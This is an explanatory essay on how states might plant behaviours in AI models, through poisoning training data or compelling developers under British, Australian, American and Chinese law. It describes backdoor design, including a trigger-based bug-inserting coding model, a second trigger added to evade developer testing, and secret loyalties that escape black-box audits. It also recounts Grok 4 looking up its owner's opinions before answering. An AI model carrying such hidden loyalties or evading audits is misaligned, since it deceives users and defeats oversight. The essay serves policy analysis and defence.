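# How governments could plant behaviours in AI models: compelling their own developers and infiltrating foreign ones

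## What it means for a state to plant a behaviour in a model

Governments have two broad ways of making an AI model behave in their favour. They can order or pressure developers under their jurisdiction, or they can covertly tamper with the training of models built abroad. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which answer questions, summarise documents and write software for people who seldom check every line. Civil servants are among these users. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on covert tampering with AI systems, cites a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. A government that influences such a model therefore gains some influence over the work people do with it.

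### How a model comes by its behaviour

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers (billions of them in a large model) that turn an input into an output. Programmers write ordinary software as instructions that a colleague can read, but a model's developer runs a training process that repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output fits the training data better. The finished file contains only numbers, so Banerjee and Aarne expect tampering to be harder to catch in a model than in a program, because a security tool can flag an altered line of code but altered training data leaves no obvious mark. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, but they usually don't release the training data.

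Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text, much of it collected from the web. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for pretraining, holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in English alone, according to Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on models' statements about themselves, explains that a base model may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data.

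Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on written examples of good answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each pair, which produces preference labels. Reinforcement learning, a method that rewards some outputs over others, uses these labels to adjust the weights so that the model more often gives the sort of answer annotators preferred.

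Different people influence each stage. Anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to pretraining, often without knowing it. The developer's employees choose the data, write the filters that discard unwanted pages, and run both stages. Data workers do much of the labelling, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this work is sensitive to rules on cross-border contracting. Some of the people who shape a model's conduct may therefore well live under a different government from the developer's.

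How an attacker can tamper with a model depends on the stage of training. An outsider can reach pretraining by putting text on public sites, but cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it generally requires an insider, who can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Outsiders have at least one way to influence post-training, though. If a developer trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, they can prompt the model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up.

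### From backdoors to secret loyalties

A planted behaviour is one that someone deliberately put into a model and did not disclose to its users. A state-directed behaviour is one that a model has because a government required or arranged it, openly or in secret. A behaviour can be one without being the other, since a company can plant a behaviour for its own profit and a government can require one in a public regulation.

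One way to plant a behaviour is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. The simplest thing to plant is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. A trigger can be a phrase, a random string or some feature of the setting. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model of 2028 that inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects an American software environment, for instance from naming styles specific to federal contractors. The bugs are subtle, and rare enough to pass for the ordinary errors of AI-written code. If that trigger fired too often during the developer's tests, the attackers could add a second condition, such as the name of a company that no tester would think to include, so that the model misbehaved only when both were present.

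A secret loyalty is more open-ended, because the model itself chooses how to act on it. It is an undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal, and their candidates include hostile states and executives at AI companies. Their research agenda places loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from acting only on a narrow trigger that the attacker defined in advance to continuously looking for an opening. Breadth of action runs from a single pre-specified act to whatever the model judges useful at the time.

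The coding model above sits near the bottom of both scales. A model that added the same flattering sentence about a government whenever the subject came up would activate broadly but act narrowly. One that lay dormant until it received a passphrase, and then worked out for itself how best to help its principal, would activate narrowly but act broadly. A model at the top of both scales needs no signal to activate and no script to follow. A planted loyalty appeals to a state because, unlike a fixed bug, it doesn't require the state to know years ahead which bug will be useful. The drawback is that the model, rather than the intelligence service, decides when it is safe to act.

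Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that these evade black-box auditing, in which testers question a model without looking at its weights. It is unclear whether present methods can produce a loyalty at the top of both scales. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency for it, but expected that to change soon. They also observe that the poisoning technique might be the same at every level. Data that gives a weak model a crude bias could give a more capable one something closer to a strategy.

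### Four questions to ask of any case

Was the behaviour intended? Did a state direct it? Was it concealed? Is it in the model's weights, or only in the service around them?

A chatbot on a website combines a model's weights with parts the operator adds, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation), filters that block certain inputs or answers, and often a search tool that feeds web pages to the model. The search tool alone can bias the answers without any change to the weights. Li and colleagues gave models articles to draw on for questions about territorial disputes. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers toward that country's claims, most strongly when they were in English and aimed at foreigners. The distinction between the weights and the added parts matters because somebody who downloads an open-weight model gets any behaviour stored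 in the weights, but not the filters on the operator's server.

The answers differ in the following cases. The last case involves Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. No government was involved, but the case is a useful comparison from a private company.

| Case | Intended? | State-directed? | Concealed? | Where is it? |
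|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss Tiananmen because published rules require it | Yes | Yes | No | Weights, service or both |
| Repeats state media because the web is full of it | Apparently not | The articles were, the model's behaviour was not | No one hid it, though users may not know | Weights |
| Writes weaker code for some customers, cause unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weights, if downloaded copies do the same |
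| Grok 4 consults Musk's views | No, according to xAI | No | Undisclosed, but visible in its reasoning log | Weights, acting through a search tool |

If published Chinese rules require a model to refuse to discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, the refusal is state-directed but not planted, because the rules are public. But the disclosure can be partial, since someone in another country who downloads the model may never have heard of the rules, and the refusal may not mention them.

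Intention matters most in the case of state media in training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and news from an app for teaching Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long runs of wording with that material. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original training data. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the base model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect.

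Li and colleagues, who count pages by outlet, find that state media supply just 0.2 percent of Chinese-language web data, compared with the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found by matching documents. Only 12 percent of those matched documents came from a known government or news site, and 12 percent of 1.64 percent is about 0.2 percent. The collections differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the state's wording reaches models through other people's pages, and that a developer who blocked every state outlet would miss most of it. State outlets supply a larger share of the pages in languages with little web text. State media of one country or another supply 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages, against 0.19 percent of English ones in 2025.

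None of this shows that anyone was aiming at models. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, and compare the mechanism to data poisoning that does not require intent. Independent publishers have contributed to it by blocking web crawlers. In English web crawls, the share of state media pages that came from editorially controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, and the researchers attribute the last jump mainly to this blocking. (State media here follows Li and colleagues' definition, which includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. With control ratings from 2022 instead of 2025, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent.) So the behaviour is not planted, and it is state-directed only in the loose sense that a state directed the articles. If a government began to publish the same articles in order to reach models, and kept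 quiet about it, the answers to the first three questions would change even though the text stayed the same.

For the weaker code, most of the answers are missing. The code could come from a poisoned model like the one Banerjee and Aarne imagine. It could also be an accident, if the training data associated some group of customers with hostile or careless writing and the association carried over into code. Tests can establish that the code is worse, but evidence of a purpose has to come from elsewhere, such as a document, a witness or the poisoned data itself.

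### The model that looked up its owner's opinions

In *Grok*, a post on his weblog, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanding a one-word answer. The reasoning log that Grok displayed showed a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, a note that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and then the answer "Israel".

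Willison looked for the cause in Grok's system prompt, which the model prints on request, but found no mention of Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources that represent all parties. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and that this influenced its answers. The wording of the question also mattered. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments.

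xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the system prompt that required independent analysis. An earlier note in the prompt, which The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reproduced, had already promised "a fix to the underlying model", so xAI itself evidently placed the cause in the weights.

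Kwon and colleagues appear to mean this episode when they describe a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views. "Systematically" may be a little strong, since Willison also relays a report of a run in which Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". If xAI's account is right, nobody caused the behaviour on purpose, so it was not a secret loyalty. But outsiders have only xAI's word for what it intended. Without the visible log and the readable prompt, they could hardly have told this accident from an instruction, and they would have the same difficulty with a government's model.

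### Jurisdiction and covert access

Compulsion is a government's use of law, or the threat of loss, to make a developer within its reach change a model. The government needs jurisdiction over the company, or at least leverage, such as a licence or large contract it could withdraw. It needs hardly any technical skill, because the developer's own engineers make the change, at whichever stage suits them, and can test the result before release. The drawback is that the developer knows, so a secret order stays secret only as long as everyone who carried it out keeps quiet.

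A government infiltrates a foreign developer when it secretly interferes with the developer's training through people, contractors or data. Banerjee and Aarne list several ways to do this, including network intrusion, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers and social engineering (tricking staff). Discovery would damage diplomatic relations and might lead to retaliation. Poisoning web pages requires the least access but gives the state the least control, while an insider in post-training gives it far more control at far greater risk.

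A successful infiltration always results in a planted behaviour, because disclosure would defeat it. When a government compels a developer to change a model, the result is a planted behaviour only if users do not learn of the change. The government can help keep it from them if the law allows it both to order the change and to forbid the developer to mention it.

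## Secret legal powers that might force a developer to alter a model

People who worry about secret orders to AI companies usually have China's National Intelligence Law in mind. But Britain, Australia and the United States also have laws that let officials order a technology company to help them and forbid it to tell anyone. Legislators wrote these laws with surveillance in mind, so it takes some argument to get from them to an altered model. The argument needs five premises:

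1. **Coverage.** The developer belongs to the class of companies that the law covers.
2. **Reach.** Officials can order the company to alter a product, as well as to hand over data.
3. **Feasibility.** The developer is technically able to make the change.
4. **Secrecy.** The law stops the developer and its staff from revealing the order.
5. **Oversight.** No court or other overseer would block it.

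All five conditions have to hold for the same law. For example, a law that let a government secretly demand records from every AI company would not let it force any of them to alter a model.

Feasibility is the easiest to grant, because researchers have already trained simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model may not need to retrain it, since it could add a line to the system prompt or send one customer's requests to a different version. Making a change that affects only the intended target is technically harder, and that precision also matters legally.

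### Britain's two kinds of notice

A technical capability notice requires a company to build or keep the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister (in practice the Home Secretary) can serve one on a postal or telecommunications operator, or on anyone who proposes to become one. The definitions in Part 9 of the Act extend well beyond phone companies. A telecommunications service includes any service that helps people create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and a communication can pass between a person and a thing. A hosted chatbot seems to fit, since a user sends text to a machine, the machine sends text back, and the company stores the exchange. A developer that only publishes weights and runs no service fits less easily. The minister can also serve this kind of notice on companies outside the UK.

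The scope of these notices is more doubtful. A notice can contain only obligations that ministers have listed in regulations, and its purpose must be to ensure that a company can help with a warrant or a demand for communications data. Under *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, a notice can require a company to hand over intercepted messages within one working day, remove encryption that it applied itself where that is reasonably practicable, give warning of planned changes to its service, and "modify" its systems for these purposes. The interception duties apply only to companies that serve more than 10,000 people, but any large AI developer would exceed that threshold. A notice can therefore require only product changes that help the government obtain data. The government could plausibly order a chatbot company to keep readable logs, but it could not use the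 same notice to make the chatbot praise a trade deal.

The regulations also allow a notice to require a capability for "interference with equipment", or hacking, in order to obtain communications or other information. Suppose a coding agent runs on a suspect's laptop, and the police have a warrant to hack it. If the developer trained the agent to copy files to the police whenever it recognised the laptop, that would be a backdoor in the sense used for AI models, and arguably also the capability the regulations describe. A court might well reject that reading. The government would also have trouble imposing such a requirement on a foreign company, because it can enforce a notice abroad only if the notice relates to interception or communications data, which excludes equipment interference.

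Part 9 contains a second power, the national security notice, which is worded far more loosely. It lets the minister require an operator to take any specified steps that the minister thinks national security requires. No regulation limits the steps. The Act's examples include providing services that help an intelligence service work more effectively, and the Act makes whatever the notice requires lawful. The government must still get a warrant for any step that would normally need one, but it is not obvious that changing a model's answers would. The wording also doesn't limit the steps to obtaining data. If a British government wanted to change in secret what a model tells people, this power looks better suited than the first. The main restriction is that the minister can give a national security notice only to an operator in the United Kingdom, and many leading AI developers have their headquarters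 elsewhere.

Both kinds of notice need the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, one of the senior judges who oversee surveillance powers. The commissioner does not make the decision afresh, but applies judicial review principles to the minister's conclusions that the notice is necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners' office, to decide instead. Before giving a notice, the minister must also consult the company and consider cost, technical feasibility and the number of users. A company that objects can refer the notice back for review. It need not comply during the review, but it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants.

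These checks offer some protection, probably most against broad changes to a model. A minister would struggle to show that skewing a chatbot's answers to every user was proportionate to any aim, but could much more easily defend a behaviour that affected only one suspected spy.

Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* supports the secrecy premise on paper. Neither the company nor anyone who works for it may reveal even that a notice exists without the minister's permission. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds to it.

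### Apple's encrypted backups

The best public test of that secrecy involved Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps iCloud encryption keys on users' own devices, so that Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant. In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice. The Washington Post soon reported it, and in February Apple withdrew the feature from Britain. The law barred Apple from discussing the notice, but the public could see that the feature was no longer available.

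Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the first hearing off the public list. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to hide the "bare details" of the case, as Computer Weekly reported in *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*, but for the time being it let the government refuse to confirm or deny that a notice existed. The judges proceeded on "assumed facts" so that they could still hear arguments in open court. On those facts, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data*, the obligations applied to iCloud users worldwide and covered more than the encrypted backups.

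American officials objected strongly, and the Home Office issued a new order that covered only British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim in October 2025 because circumstances had changed (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*). A separate claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty continued. In August 2026, Liberty (2026) announced that the tribunal had notified it of a second complaint from Apple.

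In the latest ruling, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), issued on 19 November 2026, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice", ending almost two years of official refusals to acknowledge it. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the tribunal saw no harm in confirming what adversaries could already find elsewhere. The tribunal did not decide whether the notice was lawful, but has scheduled a hearing on that question for the first half of 2027. The government does not have to withdraw the notice in the meantime. Some of the tribunal's other rulings remain sealed, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*.

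One of Apple's five grounds bears directly on AI models. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues that the Act does not allow the government to dictate which security features a company offers its customers. If the tribunal agrees, some product changes will be outside the scope of a technical capability notice even when they would help the police obtain data, and a change to a model's opinions would be even further outside it. If the tribunal rejects the argument, the government will have a precedent for ordering changes to products, but only to gain access to data.

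Apple's response also suggests that a developer might resist by withdrawing its model from Britain. Martin writes that Apple appears to have complied, in effect, by withdrawing the feature. If the developer quietly retrained the model instead, users would have no missing feature to notice.

### Australia's bar on systemic weakness

In 2018 Australia's assistance and access law added three instruments to the *Telecommunications Act 1997*. An agency can use a technical assistance request to ask a company for help, and the company may decline. A technical assistance notice compels the company to give help it is already able to give. A technical capability notice compels the company to build an ability it lacks. The Attorney-General issues this notice with the agreement of the communications minister.

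This law covers AI developers more clearly than the British one does. It applies to anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one end-user in Australia, and to anyone who develops software for use with such a service. That includes practically every company with a chatbot, and perhaps also a developer that only publishes weights. The law also goes further in letting officials seek changes to a product. The kinds of help it lists include modifying the characteristics of a service, substituting one service for another, and concealing that something has been done covertly, though not by making false statements. A compulsory notice must still relate to serious crime or national security and be reasonable and proportionate, and officials cannot use one in place of a warrant.

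An employee who reveals a notice without authority can go to prison. Advance oversight is weaker than in Britain because the 2018 scheme doesn't require a judge to approve a notice before it is issued. However, a company that receives a draft capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge.

The law's best-known safeguard is a ban on making a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, such as encryption or authentication. A weakness is systemic if it affects a whole class of technology, but not if the company selectively introduces it into technology connected with a particular person.

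Whether a behaviour triggered for only one target counts as systemic probably depends on who receives the altered model. If a company hosts an assistant and sends one suspect's requests to an altered copy that nobody else uses, the weakness looks selective and therefore permitted. If the company instead trains a backdoor into the model everyone uses, with the suspect's name as the trigger, "systemic" seems the more natural description, because every copy contains the weakness. Officials could still argue that this backdoor is selective, because it only ever acts against one person.

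Another provision supports that reading, because it bans even a targeted weakness if it creates a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access other people's secure information. Anyone who discovered the trigger might be able to use it, including against people the agency did not intend to target. A developer of open-weight models would find it particularly hard to limit a weakness to one target, because it cannot give one downloader a special copy without publishing a different file.

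However, the ban covers only electronic protection, which leaves a large gap. It plausibly applies to a model that leaks files or writes login code that lets intruders in, but it doesn't apply to one that gives a slanted account of a border dispute, since that weakens no encryption or password check. If an Australian agency demanded the slanted account, a company would have to rely on the general limits on purpose and proportionality.

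### American directives and court orders

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can order an "electronic communication service provider" to supply the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection and to keep the collection secret.

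In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other service providers with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. A company that hosts a chatbot was probably covered already, and now has very little room to argue that it isn't. The owner of the data centre it rents may now be covered too.

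But although the amendment made more companies subject to directives, it did not change the kind of help they must give, which has to serve the acquisition of foreign intelligence. A directive might therefore require a developer to build a way to collect a foreign official's conversations with a chatbot. On an ordinary reading, it could not require the developer to make the chatbot lie to that official. Altering a chatbot to coax secrets out of its user is a less clear case, and the government would have to argue that prompting the user for information counts as part of collecting it.

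Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, after the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up a renewal that the House had passed. Collection continues because the law allows it until the surveillance court's current authorisation ends, and companies must still comply with directives (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That authorisation ends on 17 March 2027, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone (*Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply. Mother Jones reported in *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) that the administration was pressing Congress to act before a Democratic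 majority took over in January, since the new Congress would probably demand stronger warrant rules.

The surveillance court approves general procedures each year, not individual targets, although a company can challenge a directive before it. The court does sometimes object. An opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, describes a ruling that criticised agencies for using filtering tools to search Americans' messages without logging the searches. The ruling is unpublished, and the public knows of it only through the press. A secret system can therefore include an overseer that objects, but outsiders have trouble judging how often it does so.

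National security letters are a much weaker basis for forcing a developer to alter a model. They often come up in discussions of secret orders because the FBI can issue one without a judge's prior approval and can forbid the recipient to mention it. But a letter to a communications company can demand only certain records, such as a subscriber's name, address and billing details, not changes to a model.

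The All Writs Act comes closest to a general power to make a company change something. This 1789 statute lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order that made a phone company help the FBI install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a line. The Court considered whether the company was too far removed from the investigation, whether the order placed an unreasonable burden on it, and whether the FBI needed its help. All three factors favoured the order, because the suspects were using the company's lines, the company already used pen registers for its own purposes, and the FBI had no other practical way to record the numbers.

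In 2016 the government tried to extend this precedent to the writing of new software. The FBI had an iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, and could not guess the passcode without risking the data. A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system without the limits on guessing. The order allowed Apple to tie the software to that one phone. Apple refused, arguing that the tool would endanger other customers once it existed and that compelling it to write code violated its freedom of speech. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

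Before the California court ruled on Apple's objections, a magistrate judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case. He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government such a power and had not done so, and that a court should not use an old general statute to grant it instead. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help, and the Justice Department dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act can force a company to write software that weakens its own product.

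A backdoor in a model that is tied to one suspect's account closely resembles software tied to one phone, and a developer that hosts the account is not far removed from the case. The developer's burden might be smaller than Apple's if changing the system prompt was enough. But a court can use the Act only to support a matter properly before it, such as a search warrant. An official who wanted a model to favour American foreign policy would have no warrant for the order to support.

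Secrecy would also depend on the judge. The All Writs Act contains no gag rule, but a court can seal an order and forbid the company to disclose it. The San Bernardino dispute was public from the start, and Apple's chief executive answered the order with an open letter to customers.

### What the public record can reveal

None of the British or American orders described here went to an AI developer, and none of the rulings concerned a model's weights or training. The argument that these powers could apply to models rests on statutory wording and analogy, not on a documented example. The wording fits surveillance through a model much better than political influence through one, though Britain's national security notice is the main exception.

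The lack of an example is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders have no reliable way to find one. In February 2026, a year after newspapers reported the Apple notice, someone was still trying to get information about it from the Home Office. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could refuse to confirm or deny that it held any, under an exemption for security bodies. The Home Office would presumably respond the same way to a question about a notice to an AI company.

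Apple's notice became public because someone leaked it, a feature visibly disappeared, and the company had the money and the will to fight. If a developer agreed to retrain a model, none of this might happen. Still, the leak came within weeks of the notice, and retraining a model at a large laboratory could involve many engineers, any of whom might object. Changing one customer's system prompt might involve only two or three. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against large, long-running alterations than against small ones. It is far from conclusive even for large operations, since the CIA's hidden ownership of the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG went unacknowledged for decades.

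## China's rules for what its models may say

China regulates the political content of its models through published rules, some of which set exact pass marks, whereas orders under the British, Australian and American laws can stay secret. The Chinese rules range from a general principle about socialist values to what developers must do to a model's weights.

### From socialist values to a public register

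China's basic rules for generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans several kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Many countries ban some of these too, but fewer would ban content for "harming the nation's image", as Article 4 does.

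Other articles require providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, write clear rules for the people who label data, and train those people in legal compliance. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it. Inspectors can make a provider explain where its data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works.

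The penalties look mild for rules of this kind. Where no other law sets a punishment, regulators can warn a company, order a correction and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. An earlier draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan and required a government review of every model. The final version dropped the fines and limited the review to services offered to the public, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*.

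That review gives the regulator most of its power, because a company must pass it before launch. Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. In practice, this includes general chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" in which the company files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and its generative AI service with the provincial office. An app that only calls someone else's filed model goes through a separate registration.

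By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counts 48 more for January and February 2026 (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and another 72 for March and April, for a total of 868 if none withdrew. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on the list by March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

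### The pass marks

The Measures don't define how well a model must behave. A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set numerical thresholds in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and companies submit an assessment against them when they file. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025.

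The two texts list the same 31 risks and use the same pass marks. Eight of the risks are violations of socialist core values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
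| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the risks |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions for each checking method | At least 90% free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
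| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The developer draws the test questions from banks it builds itself. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk involving core values or discrimination and at least 20 for each other risk. The developer should update it monthly. The two refusal banks need at least 500 questions each. The developer also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly.

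The 90 percent mark is an average over all the risks. If a developer wrote only the minimum 50 questions for each of the eight core-values risks, those questions would make up 400 of the 2,000. A model that gave unacceptable answers to half of them and acceptable answers to all the others would score exactly 90 percent. The refusal test is stricter, since a model may answer no more than 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

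It is somewhat unclear how binding these rules are. The "T" in the 2025 standard's number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. Only the 5 percent rule for sources and the 90 percent mark for answers are in its main text, and the other figures are in an appendix "for Reference". Its American translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But a company that ignored the standard would still have to persuade the regulator to accept its filing. For that reason, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, treats the standards as more than advisory.

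### Training a model to pass

Suppose a developer wants to include a foreign newspaper's website in its pretraining data. It samples 100 articles and finds seven that count as illegal, perhaps because they support Tibetan independence. Seven percent is over the limit, so the developer must leave out the whole site, even the legal articles. If it had found three, it could have collected the site and filtered out the illegal pages. TC260 also banned the use of any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, although that clause is missing from the training-data chapter of the 2025 standard.

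Filtering can't keep a model from learning about banned subjects. The hand check allows problems in 4 percent of items, which would be 40 million documents in a dataset of a billion. A large model that meets the standard will probably still have been trained on text about the Tiananmen crackdown, so post-training has to determine how it responds to questions about the subject.

For this stage, the standards distinguish ordinary annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to avoid the listed risks. The developer writes separate rules for each, and at least one reviewer must approve each safety example. The developer can then train the model on approved answers and use preference labels to reward similar ones. Output safety must be one of the main measures of quality during training.

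The 2025 standard suggests that developers use the test questions to improve the model and then test it again. Researchers normally avoid training on test questions, because a good score is then weak evidence of how the model handles new ones. A regulator who cares mainly about known sensitive topics may not mind this limitation.

The last test in the table prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse anything political. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model can refuse only 15 in a sample of 300. It therefore has to discuss Chinese politics without harming the national image. Neither standard supplies sample answers, so the safest course for a developer is probably to train the model on official phrasing. The model would then refuse some questions and repeat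 the government's positions on others.

The standards give developers a strong reason to put the behaviour in the model's weights rather than rely on a website filter. Both standards define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers afterwards shouldn't count towards the 90 percent. A system prompt might count, since it acts before the model answers, though training is more dependable. Filters are still part of the scheme. The 2024 text required companies to check what users type and to take measures, such as suspension, against anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day.

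The company may do the whole assessment itself or hire someone to do it. Under the 2024 rules, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for legality all sign the report, so that named managers answer for the result. Companies could still test their models with easy questions. CEIAS points out that the prompts for measuring wrongful refusals are not public and that companies most likely write them, so a model could keep its measured refusal rate under 5 percent and still refuse many harmless questions close to sensitive subjects.

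The secrecy of the questions also makes it harder to distinguish state-directed behaviour from planted behaviour. The rules are public, but the keyword lists and approved answers are not, so a user can find out that Chinese models must protect the national image but not which words trigger a refusal.

### Shares, party cells and cheap computing

Officials can also influence a developer without a written rule. A state investor can hold shares with special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more party members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to accommodate it. The organisation's secretary may be a senior manager, who could raise an official concern about a model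 without a written order.

Chinese officials may also have financial leverage over developers. In a joint report of November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee argued that leading Chinese developers are surviving heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees were making a case against dependence on Chinese models, but if they are right about the losses, developers have good reason to keep officials happy. Threatening to withdraw subsidised computing would be a form of compulsion. However, state support does not show that anyone has used this leverage to alter a model.

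DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped to draft the 2025 standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This gave the companies a chance to argue for tests they could pass and an early view of what the authorities wanted.

### Two readings of the National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) requires any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to fifteen days, or prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime.

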